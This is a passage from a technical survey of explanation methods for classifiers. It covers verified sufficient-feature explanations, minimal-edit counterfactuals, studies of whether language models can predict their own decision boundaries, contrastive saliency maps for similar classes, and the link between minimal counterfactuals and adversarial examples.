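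On German traffic signs, this cut the average time from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, which is still almost three hours. The time fell by 41% on digits and 36% on CIFAR-10. Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that search for sufficient sets using heuristics or sampling. At most 25% of these methods' sets were sufficient on any data set, and on CIFAR-10 the rates were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. Anchors is designed only to find sets that usually keep the class the same, so this test is stricter than its aim, but its output doesn't guarantee sufficiency.

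A program can save more time by freeing many features at once, but it can't free every feature that passes a test on its own. In the either-or classifier, each feature passes, but freeing both allows the class to change. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the verifier produce a linear upper bound on each rival's lead over the predicted class. The bound is the sum of a starting value and a worst-case contribution from each feature. If the starting value and the contributions of the freed features add up to no more than zero for every rival, the program can safely free those features together. It then recalculates the bounds with fewer features left to consider, which makes them tighter, and repeats.

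The table compares FAME with VeriX+, the best earlier program, on two networks that classify digits and two that classify traffic signs. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 224 / 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 114 / 33.8 |
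| Signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 333 / 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 322 / 138.1 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. Its sets are always sufficient, but they may contain features that only a more exact verifier could remove, so the last column adds a final run of VeriX+. The sets from VeriX+ alone are minimal but often larger, so a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest possible one.

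Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports tests on five larger architectures, including a ResNet and an Inception model, but only with handwritten digits. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) divides features into those that provably don't matter, those for which it has found a change of class, and those the verifier couldn't settle.

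This is real progress, but the guarantees hold only within the chosen radius. In the FAME experiments, each free pixel could change by at most 0.05 on the digits and 0.01 on the signs. Even then, the smallest average explanation size was 114 of a digit's 784 pixels. An unordered list of pixels is also less convenient than a ranking.

### Inputs that change in whole steps

Words and many table columns can't change by a small fraction, so distance for these inputs usually counts edits or steps. Edit distance, for example, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. In their text experiment, Hsieh and colleagues instead changed the list of numbers that represents each word inside the network. This makes it possible to use gradients, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any word, so the result can rank the words but may not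 show which words to write instead.

A minimal-edit explanation gives an actual replacement. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up word scores and calls a review negative if the total is below zero. It gives −3 to "terrible", −1 to "slow", +2 to "great" and 0 to everything else. Take the sentence:

"The plot was slow and the ending was terrible."

The total is −4. Replacing "slow" with "great" or deleting "terrible" raises it to −1, so neither edit changes the class. Replacing "terrible" with "great" raises it to +1 and makes the review positive. The distance is therefore one edit out of nine words, and that replacement is the explanation.

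The ranking depends on which replacements the search allows. If we add "superb" to the vocabulary with a score of +5, replacing any word with it, even the opening "The", makes the review positive. Every word is then one edit from the boundary, so the words all tie. A useful search needs further restrictions, such as requiring a grammatical sentence or preferring replacements with a similar role.

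In principle, an analyst can find the distance by trying each edit alone, then every pair of edits, and so on until the class changes. If no single edit changes it, the distance is proven to be at least two. But with 1,000 possible replacements per word, this sentence has 9,000 single substitutions and 36 million double ones. In practice, analysts test likely keywords first, which means they can no longer prove a lower bound.

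For tables, Gower's distance puts different columns on a common scale. It divides the change in each column by that column's range and averages the results, so 0 means identical rows and 1 means opposite extremes in every column. If ages run from 17 to 96 and education has 24 evenly spaced levels, a change of one level counts as much as a change of 3.4 years in age. The choice of range therefore affects Gower's distance in the same way that the choice of units affects an ℓ2 distance.

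### Asking language models about their own boundaries

A language model that classifies an input can also write a counterfactual explanation of its own answer, without any search. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether these explanations are valid, meaning the model changes its answer when given the edited input, and minimal, meaning no smaller edit would change the answer.

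They built three small tables containing every possible combination of a few columns:

- Income: 1,920 combinations of age and education. The model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000.
- House prices: 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model predicts whether the price exceeds $1.5 million.
- Heart disease: 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The model predicts whether the person has the disease.

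Each row became a short description in words. Because the tables were complete, asking a model to classify every row revealed its whole decision boundary and the nearest row of the other class. Earlier studies of self-explanation lacked this information. The excess distance of an answer is its Gower's distance from the original row minus that nearest row's distance from the original. If the nearest row of the other class is 0.05 away and the model proposes one that is 0.21 away, the excess is 0.16.

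Seven models each wrote a counterfactual for every row under each of two instructions. The researchers asked only for a counterfactual in the first, while in the second they asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction and explained how distance was measured. They then submitted each edited row in a fresh conversation so that the earlier answer couldn't influence the new one.

Under the plain instruction, the counterfactuals were nearly always valid but changed the input far more than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, with average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tables. In 46% of cases where o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed a house with the maximum value in every column. This changes the prediction but gives almost no information about where the boundary is.

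Under the minimal instruction, the edits usually became too small. On the income table, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. For o3, validity fell to about 40%, while its excess distances dropped to 0.02 or less. These low distances overstate o3's performance because the average includes only valid answers, and a very small edit is valid mainly when the row was already close to the boundary.

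The models rarely gave exact answers. The table shows the percentage of rows for which each model found a nearest row of the other class, first under the plain instruction and then under the minimal one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 / 31.5 | 0.00 / 9.94 | 0.15 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.33 / 8.80 | 0.00 / 7.31 | 0.00 / 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.89 / 3.94 | 0.06 / 11.6 | 0.05 / 19.0 |
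| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 19.7 / 4.22 | 0.19 / 13.2 | 0.42 / 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.95 / 20.7 | 0.00 / 9.50 | 0.00 / 9.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7 / 31.1 | 0.00 / 11.2 | 0.00 / 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.27 / 26.2 | 0.00 / 23.9 | 0.00 / 17.5 |

The averages were 2.89% and 14.9%. Stronger models were not clearly better, and Gemma 2, the smallest model tested, had the highest score in the table.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the pattern, mostly using Llama 3.3. The pattern held with three other measures of distance, twenty rewordings of each instruction and a more random setting of the model. An unstable boundary didn't explain it either, since 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for the strongest models. Given four rows, o3 always identified the closest one, although models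 without extended reasoning did so only 58% to 72% of the time.

They suspect that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B computed distances correctly but wrote as though some other model would make the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own response to each candidate hardly helped. Validity on house prices rose from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the excess distance rose too. Thirty transcripts from one model are weak evidence about the cause, but the failure itself is well established for these seven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

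Later work has come closest to a replication with text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then to make minimal edits that would change their own answers. They measured how much of the original text survived:

closeness = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

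The edits were generally small, and larger models changed their own answers more often, with validity rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This seems more encouraging than the results on tabular data, but the models ranged from about 1 billion parameters to over 70 billion, so the trend includes very weak ones. Replacing one strongly worded phrase in a review with its opposite also moves the input well past the boundary, whereas a small change in age or floor area may not reach it. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that any edit was the smallest possible, since nobody can list every possible sentence.

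One of their prompts, which asked the models to name the key evidence for their answer and then edit it, produced a similar trade-off. The edits became smaller and matched human annotations better, but they were less likely to change the answer. An explanation that looks more sensible to a person can therefore be a worse guide to the model's behavior.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports a related problem in deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. LLaMA-3.1-8B sometimes edited every conflicting attribute, even though a minimal explanation would have changed only one.

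Users should check such an explanation by submitting the edited input in a new conversation. If the answer changes, they can look for a smaller edit by undoing one change at a time, querying the model again, and keeping each reversal that preserves the new answer. For a small table, classifying every row and finding the nearest one with a different answer is safer.

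## Showing what separates two similar classes

Two species of bird may differ only in beak shape. An ordinary saliency map for either species tends to highlight most of the bird, because the head, wings and body raise the scores of both. The two maps look much alike, and the beak hardly stands out in either. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever supports both species equally.

Adding a third feature to the two-feature example shows this. Suppose x₃ measures how dark the wings are, and dark wings are equally good evidence for both classes:

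A = 4x₁ + x₂ + 6x₃

B = x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A's score | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient of B's score | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Gradient of the margin | 3 | −4 | 0 |

Both gradient maps rank x₃ first, although no change to x₃ can affect the choice between A and B. The gradient of the margin has a zero x₃ component. At the input (6, 2, 5), the boundary distance is 2 and the displacement is (−1.2, +1.6, 0), so adding x₃ has changed neither.

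For photographs, the gradient of the margin is often a scatter of isolated pixels, so a birdwatcher can't tell from it where to look. Researchers have therefore tried to show the difference between two classes in a more readable form, such as a pair of matching regions or a new picture. Most of these methods don't measure the distance to the boundary.

### Moving an example without irrelevant change

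In an early method from medical research, *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (Golland, 2001) used a support vector machine that could tell patients from healthy people to study how the shape of an organ differs between the two groups. This kind of classifier places each input in a space with many more dimensions and separates the classes there with a flat boundary. An input's score depends only on how far it lies along w, the normal vector of that boundary, so moving the input at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

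If the input changes by a small step dx, its position in the larger space changes by some vector dz. Part of dz lies along w and changes the score. The remainder, e, is irrelevant to the decision. The discriminative direction is the step of a fixed length that minimises

‖e‖² = ‖dz‖² − (dz·w)² / ‖w‖²

The method penalises e because members of one class also differ from one another. A step with a large irrelevant part could make a patient's organ look more like another patient's, and a researcher might mistake that for an effect of the disease. In the three-feature example, any change to x₃ is entirely irrelevant, so the discriminative direction does not change x₃.

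For a linear classifier, the best step lies along w and the irrelevant part is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, a common choice for curved boundaries, all steps of the same length move the input equally far in the larger space. The best step then follows the gradient of the score, though some irrelevant change usually remains because no real input corresponds to a pure move along w. With a quadratic kernel, scaling the whole input up or down moves it further in the larger space than an equally long step at right angles. The penalty therefore makes the best step involve less scaling than the gradient would.

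The method gives a direction but not a distance. Golland recommends computing the direction at the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary, and giving more weight to those with large gradients because they should be closer to the boundary. This agrees with the linear distance formula, in which a larger gradient means a smaller distance for support vectors whose scores are equal in size.

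In a test on two artificial clouds of points, linear, quadratic and Gaussian classifiers gave the same directions where there was enough data to determine the boundary. They disagreed where data was sparse, so the direction there can depend on the choice of kernel.

For the medical study, Golland trained a Gaussian classifier on brain scans of people with schizophrenia and a matched control group, using the positions of points on the surface of the right hippocampus. Because the features were positions, the discriminative direction could be shown as a deformation on that surface. The deformation was concentrated in the bulbous head of the hippocampus and had opposite signs for patients and controls. The next four support vectors in each group gave almost the same picture. This consistency is reassuring, but all the pictures came from one classifier, and Golland doesn't report how accurately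 it separated the groups.

### Multiplying three saliency maps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, build a contrastive map from ordinary ones. They want to highlight regions that are informative about the predicted class A but not about the contrast class B, and where the classifier is confident. Their discriminant map multiplies three quantities at each location:

discriminant map = (map for A) × (highest value in the map for B − map for B) × (map for confidence)

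The middle factor is the complement of B's map, so it is large where B gets little support and zero where B gets the most. SCOUT computes each map by multiplying the gradient of the relevant output at a layer inside the network by that layer's activations. A second discriminant map, with the classes swapped, highlights the matching region in a real image of class B.

The three-feature example can illustrate the first two factors, using raw scores instead of the class probabilities SCOUT uses. At (6, 2, 5), multiplying each feature by its gradient gives (24, 2, 30) for A and (6, 10, 30) for B. The complement of B's map is (24, 20, 0), and multiplying it by A's map gives (576, 40, 0). Swapping the classes gives (36, 280, 0). The shared feature, x₃, is zero in both products, which leaves x₁ as the main sign of A and x₂ as the main sign of B.

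But multiplication can also remove a real difference. If x₃ had a weight of 9 in A's score and 6 in B's, it would contribute 15 to a margin of 25. Its value in the discriminant map would still be zero, because x₃ remains the strongest evidence for B. Subtracting the scores would preserve this contribution.

Wang and Vasconcelos added the confidence map because the maps for two similar classes overlap over much of the object, so the first two factors can't isolate a small detail. They tried three measures of confidence: the highest class probability, a measure based on how evenly the probabilities are spread, and the output of a separate network trained to predict which images are difficult. The separate network worked best. All three versions located distinguishing bird parts better than the ordinary map for class A, and the improvement was larger when the contrast class was similar to the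 predicted one.

SCOUT shows where the evidence for two classes differs, but not how much of that evidence would have to change to alter the decision. It doesn't search for a changed input or compute a distance.

### Swapping regions between two photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that does count changes. It starts with a query image of class A and a distractor, a real image that the classifier assigns to class B. It then looks for the smallest number of regions that must be copied from the distractor into the query before the classifier assigns the query to B. For a photograph of a Crested Auklet and a distractor of a Red Faced Cormorant, the method highlights the beak in both pictures.

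The swap takes place inside the network. Its convolutional layers turn a picture into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one patch. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Replace one cell of the query with one cell of the distractor, and compute the probability of class B from the altered grid.
2. Repeat this for every pair of cells, and keep the replacement that gives B the highest probability.
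3. Continue with the remaining cells until B scores higher than A.

A 7 × 7 grid requires 2,401 trials for the first replacement, and a 14 × 14 grid requires 38,416. To save time, Goyal and colleagues developed a version that uses gradients to choose each replacement. On bird photographs, this version found the same solution as the full search 79.98% of the time.

The number of replacements is a kind of distance, similar to the ℓ0 norm, but it measures the distance towards one particular photograph. Because the search chooses one replacement at a time, it can miss a smaller set of replacements that works only in combination.

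The explanation can also depend on the distractor. In the three-feature example, with a distractor at (2, 6, 5), replacing either x₁ or x₂ changes the classification to B, and the search picks x₂ because it gives B the larger lead. With a distractor at (2, 3, 5), replacing x₂ isn't enough, so the search picks x₁. Replacing x₃ doesn't help in either case. Wang and Vasconcelos report that performance in the earlier experiments was nearly independent of the distractor, but average performance can stay similar while the explanations of individual images change.

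They compared SCOUT with region swapping on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 15 body parts marked. A highlighted part counted as correct if its attributes, such as colour, differed enough between the two species. They chose the second species at random to imitate a beginner, and used a weaker network's prediction to imitate an expert, because that prediction is more likely to be a plausible mistake.

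On a VGG16 network, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 with random contrast species and 0.64 with similar ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.56 for swapping. SCOUT was also over a thousand times faster, processing 26.51 images per second while swapping processed 0.02. The precision scores are less impressive than they look because the test accepted 80% of all combinations of a part and a pair of species as correct, so highlighting almost any part of the bird could often count as a success.

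Free swapping can also put a cell from a wing where the beak should be. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both cells to show the same part of the object and draw replacements from several distractors. On three data sets of similar-looking classes, their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently than a competing method's, and the search was about ten times faster. Using several distractors also reduced the number of replacements.

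### Drawing the other class

A generative network can generate the changed image instead of copying parts of another photograph. *ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) trains such a network for classifiers with two classes. Given an image, the network produces a version that belongs to the other class and a mask of the pixels that need to change. A composite image combines the new pixels inside the mask with the original pixels outside it.

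Training rewards pictures that look real and composites that the classifier assigns to the other class. It also penalises masks that are large, ragged or half-transparent. The penalty on size stops once the mask covers less than a chosen share of the picture, so training does not push the network towards the smallest possible change. Samangouei and colleagues want the change to be "localized but not minimal", since a viewer would learn very little from one or two altered pixels. The resulting composite lies across the decision boundary, but its distance from the original does not estimate the distance to the boundary.

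The method was tested on images of digits, clothing and faces, and on 72,000 ultrasound images of the heart. In the ultrasound task, the classifier had to distinguish a view that shows two chambers from one that shows four. The altered images suggested that it relied mainly on the right ventricle and the shape of the pericardium, the sac around the heart. It did not appear to rely on the right atrium, although the right atrium, like the right ventricle, is visible only in the four-chamber view.

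To check whether the generated images contained the right information, the researchers used them in place of one class's real training images, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy on real test images.

| Task | First class replaced | Second class replaced | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, two or four chambers | 95.5% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Faces without or with glasses | 93.6% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
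| Faces without or with a moustache | 76.65% | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| Coat or pullover | 75.8% | 73.7% | 94.1% |
| Digit 4 or 9 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The method did well when the classes differed by a distinct object or stroke, but poorly on coats and pullovers. However, the test measures how well the images represent their class, which is not quite the same as explaining the original classifier. A generator could draw perfect glasses even if the classifier had been responding to something else that usually accompanies them.

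Samangouei and colleagues treated the masks as saliency maps and replaced the highlighted segments with noise. The effect on the classifier was usually about as large as, or larger than, with occlusion, a method that covers parts of the picture in turn. This is more direct evidence that the masks fall on regions the classifier uses.

### Comparing the network before and after a change

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, also alter the image, but they base the explanation on how the network's internal features respond. Their method, Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE), looks for a changed image x′ that minimises

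S_A(x′)² − S_B(x′)² + γ · (mean squared change in the scores of all other classes)

where S_A and S_B are the scores of the predicted and contrast classes. The ℓ2 length of the change can't exceed 2. The last term discourages the search from raising a third class by accident. The squares create a problem when B's score starts below zero, because making it even more negative also reduces the total, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

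The length limit keeps the change small but doesn't minimize it. The search can stop short of the boundary or go well past it, so CCE doesn't measure the distance to the boundary.

CCE next computes a map for class B on both images, using a variant of Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradients. Locations where the map increases form the negative saliency map, which shows what the image would need to be classified as B, and locations where it decreases form the positive map. CCE averages both maps over five changed images and five noisy copies of the original.

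When the image shows a flamingo and the contrast class is spoonbill, the negative map highlights the head, whereas the Grad-CAM maps for the two birds look almost the same. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' formula, a location that stays the same gets zero in both maps before rescaling, so the positive map shows what the change suppressed. This doesn't fit their interpretation that the positive map emphasises the similarity of the birds' bodies.

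On 1,000 images with a ResNet-50, CCE had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores, at 40.06, compared with 38.91 for SCOUT and 37.56 for Grad-CAM. The lead is small, and this test used the version of CCE that explains a single class, so it provides little evidence of how well the method separates two classes.

In the paper's timings, CCE took 4.17 seconds per image and SCOUT took 16.17. The SCOUT figure is hard to reconcile with Wang and Vasconcelos, who reported 78.54 images per second for SCOUT on a ResNet-50. Differences in implementation probably matter more here than differences between the methods, so anyone choosing on speed should time both.

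### Comparing an image with a group

The methods so far all explain a difference through the classifier's outputs. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an image with real examples of the other class. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether students will pass a language test, mainly from their writing scores. One student reads poorly but writes as well as the average student who passes, and the model predicts a fail. Improving the student's writing might be the shortest way across the boundary, but the student differs from those who pass in reading.

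DiffCAM works on the features in the last layer before the classifier's scores. Let z be the image's features, averaged over the picture, and let μ be the average for a reference group. The matrix S describes how much the group's members vary in each feature and how the features vary together. The method finds the direction in which the image differs most from the group relative to the variation within it:

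w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

It then weights the network's feature maps by the entries of w and sums them to make the saliency map. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of S to keep the inverse stable.

The ratio that DiffCAM maximises equals (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ) along the direction w. This is a squared distance from the image to the centre of the group, not to the decision boundary. It gives more weight to differences in features that vary little within the group.

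Because w doesn't depend on the class scores, the map can highlight a difference that has no effect on the decision. Suppose the reference examples of class B in the three-feature example average (2, 6, 1) and vary equally in every feature. The input (6, 2, 5) differs from them by (4, −4, 4), so x₃ receives as much weight as x₁ and x₂, even though it doesn't affect the choice between A and B. The map correctly shows how the input differs from the group, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the classifier chose A over B.

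Li and colleagues used the CUB-200 test to compare DiffCAM with region swapping, CounteRGAN and GALORE. CounteRGAN generates changed images, and GALORE is a later framework by Wang and Vasconcelos whose results here match SCOUT's. All results in the table are for a ResNet-50. Recall is the share of distinguishing parts that the map finds, and part agreement measures whether the regions in the two pictures show the same parts. Each cell gives the result for random contrast species, then for similar ones.

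| Method | Precision | Recall | Part agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
| CounteRGAN | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| GALORE | 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| DiffCAM | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.20 |

DiffCAM has the highest precision with both random and similar contrast species, but only by 0.01 or 0.02. Every method is much less precise when the species are similar, which is when a user most needs a contrastive map. DiffCAM's largest lead is in recall with random contrast species, where it scores 0.15 and GALORE scores 0.09. With similar species, its recall is no better than CounteRGAN's, and its main advantage is higher part agreement.

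On chest X-rays, the maps located signs of pneumonia slightly better than Grad-CAM's, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.492 compared with 0.467. For collapsed lungs, the figures were 0.093 and 0.076, so neither method was reliable.

The reference group can also come from the image's own class. When Li and colleagues compared misclassified handwritten zeros with ordinary zeros, the maps highlighted broken loops and stray marks. DiffCAM needs no class scores, so it also works on networks that have no decision boundary to measure because they learned from unlabelled images.

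### Can people learn the difference?

A contrastive explanation that shows what separates two classes should help a person learn to tell them apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this on bird classification and found that people who saw counterfactual explanations along with the training examples did better than people who saw only the examples.

In that experiment, boxes marked the important regions but the rest of each picture stayed visible, so learners could also pick up other clues. Wang and Vasconcelos darkened everything outside the highlighted regions. They also chose a harder pair of species, the Kentucky Warbler and *Setophaga citrina*, which people can't tell apart by colour alone. In a first test of 20 pictures, all the students answered "Don't know" to every picture. They then studied 10 pairs of birds and took a second test of 20 pictures without any help.

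| What the students saw while learning | Mean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Regions highlighted by SCOUT | 95% |
| The entire picture | 77% |
| Random regions | 60% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The most useful comparison is with students who saw the entire picture, which contains everything the regions show. SCOUT's regions raised accuracy by 18 percentage points over that group, which is encouraging evidence that they direct attention to the right places. But the main text doesn't state how many students took part, and the experiment covered only one pair of species. No group learned from an ordinary saliency map, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from contrasting the two classes and how much from hiding the background.

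A more recent paper, *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025), describes a teaching method that turns an image of one category into a similar image of another, even when few training images are available. The paper covers butterflies, black holes and diseases of the retina, and reports user studies in which the transformations helped people tell the categories apart. These images can show what a distinguishing feature looks like in the other class, whereas a heat map only shows where to look for it.

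Wang, Wang and colleagues showed 100 students three kinds of map for ImageNet pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 4.34 with CCE, 4.02 with Grad-CAM and 2.93 with I-GOS, another saliency method. These ratings measure how convincing people found the maps, not what they learned from them, and a tidy but inaccurate map might be rated just as highly. The students guessed how the model might classify each picture only before they saw the maps, so we can't tell whether the maps improved their predictions.

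### Choosing the contrast class

When somebody has a particular alternative in mind, the analyst should use that alternative as the contrast class. For example, a doctor may be deciding between two kinds of lesion, or a student may have mistaken one bird for another. The choice affects which features appear, since an apple differs from an orange mainly in colour but from a banana mainly in shape. When there is no obvious alternative, the analyst can use the class that a weaker model predicts for the same image, as the expert setting in SCOUT's experiments suggests.

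The nearest class is a better choice for measuring how easily the decision could change to any other class, even an odd one, like the turtle that DeepFool found close to a whale. An odd neighbour is of little use for teaching, however, because people don't need help telling a whale from a turtle.

When a classifier has more than two classes, region swapping can produce features that belong to a third class, C, because it stops when B scores higher than A. It therefore needs the same check as any other targeted search. CCE's penalty on other scores makes this outcome less likely but requires a longer change. In the earlier three-class example, the nearest tie between A and B is at a distance of 2.39 if C's score is kept exactly constant, compared with 2.11 if it can vary.

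Training a new two-class model on A and B avoids the interference, but the explanation then applies to the new model, which may rely on different features from the original. SCOUT and DiffCAM don't produce a changed input, so there is no new classification to check. Their maps can correctly show the difference between A and B even when a small change to the input would switch the classification to C.

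## Why the smallest change is usually an adversarial example

A photograph and the nearest point on the decision boundary usually look identical. The difference between them is the smallest change that would alter the classification, but someone who compares the two pictures learns nothing about how a dog differs from a wolf. This is partly because of the search problem and partly because of the shape of trained networks' boundaries.

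### One search problem with two names

Someone who wants the smallest counterfactual that leads to class B solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ that the classifier assigns to B

Someone who wants the smallest adversarial example that leads to class B solves this one:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all inputs x′ that the classifier assigns to B

If both searches measure distance with the same norm and permit the same changes, they give the same answers. Neither search uses information about what the input really shows, so neither can separate a meaningful change from one that merely fools the classifier.

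The practical methods are also close relatives. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for a counterfactual by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the classifier's output, y′ is the desired output, and λ increases until the two nearly match. This is a penalty method, like Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the two-feature example, where A = 4x₁ + x₂, B = x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (6, 2), let f be the margin, y′ be zero and d be the squared ℓ2 distance. The solution is

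displacement = −(λm / (1 + λ‖w‖²)) w

With λ = 1, the displacement is (−1.15, +1.54) and leaves a margin of 0.38. With λ = 100, the margin falls to 0.004 and the displacement rounds to (−1.2, +1.6), which is the step DeepFool takes.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares popular methods from the two fields more generally. It identifies conditions under which the methods are equivalent and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. An equivalence between the methods, however, can't show whether their shared output explains anything.

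Whether x′ is adversarial depends on its true class, which appears in neither problem. In the two-feature example, the classifier assigns class B just beyond the boundary point (4.8, 3.6). If the true class is A when x₁ is above 5 and B otherwise, the classifier is right there. If the threshold is 3 instead, the true class there is A and the classifier is wrong. The classifier, the displacement and the saliency map are identical in both cases.

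### Why the change is invisible

A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, one for each of three colours at 224 × 224 pixels. Let each value run from 0 to 1. Suppose the margin is linear, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 10. Shifting every value by t against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by

150,528 × 0.01 × t ≈ 1,505t

A shift of about 0.0066, or 1.7 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, therefore reaches the boundary. Rounded up to two whole levels, the shift lowers the margin by 11.8, which is enough to change the class.

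The shift works because all the small changes move the margin in the same direction. If their signs were random, a shift of the same size would typically change the margin by only 0.026, almost 400 times less. Ordinary camera noise can therefore leave the classification unchanged even when the boundary is less than two grey levels away.

The displacement has an ℓ2 length of 2.58, while a plain mid-grey picture has a length of 194. It makes a poor saliency map because every value changes by the same amount, so no part of the picture stands out. Real networks have uneven weights, so their maps vary across the image, but the change can still be spread thinly over most of it.

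### Many short routes out of one picture

A real network also has many other boundary points that are almost as close to the input as the nearest one. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classified correctly. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

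For each image, they searched for the shortest ℓ2 change that altered the class. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. All the distances are upper bounds.

They report each network's accuracy when an attack can move an image only a limited distance along one of the first ten directions. The table converts these accuracies into the number of images out of 100 whose class changed.

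| Length allowed | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a change of length 0.25, spread evenly, alters each value by little more than one grey level. In the ordinary network, the distance along the tenth direction was that short for 89 of the 100 images. Distances kept growing slowly and smoothly up to the 50th direction, where the changes were still too faint to notice. In the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at about the 20th direction. Two larger networks gave similar results.

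A linear classifier couldn't behave like this. With ten classes, it has nine margins, and a change perpendicular to all nine gradients leaves every margin unchanged. If we ignore pixel limits, an exact search would run out of directions after nine, so finding 50 short ones requires a curved decision boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found, and the boundary was usually close along these. This is good evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or the tips of sharp spikes. But their analysis left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. In the ordinary network, this could exclude more than half of the directions they tried, and the boundary may be much farther away in those directions. The number of short directions also depends on the data. With handwritten digits, the search found fewer than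 30 for over 95% of the images.

Suppose the shortest change to an image has a length of 0.10 and the tenth shortest, at right angles to it, has a length of 0.20. The two lengths differ by only about half a grey level per pixel value, so a slightly inaccurate search could return either change. Reporting the lengths of several perpendicular changes would help, because the shortest deserves special attention only if the others are clearly longer.

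The boundary's curvature adds to the problem. Paiton and colleagues measured it for 50 of the images, using networks with smooth units. The boundary curved more near the adversarial points than between two ordinary test images, and more along the directions they had found than along random ones. The normal vector changes quickly where the boundary curves sharply, so a small error in locating the boundary point can noticeably change a map of that vector. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, which should make such maps more stable.

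Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Entropy, which is higher when the neighbours are spread more evenly over the classes, rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and fell only for birds and ships. In the larger pair of networks, it rose for only six of the ten classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that closeness in an adversarially trained network is less related to similarity in meaning. An untargeted search may therefore be less likely to find a sensible contrast class.

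The changes looked more meaningful after adversarial training. Some ships that the network classified as cars had gained shapes like wheels. One picture with a change of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a change of length 1.2 still clearly looked like a horse, so no single length separates invisible changes from meaningful ones.

### Why boundaries lie so close to photographs

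Researchers disagree about why the distances are so short. The answer affects how to interpret a boundary map, because the features it highlights could be evidence the network uses or a side effect of how it learned.

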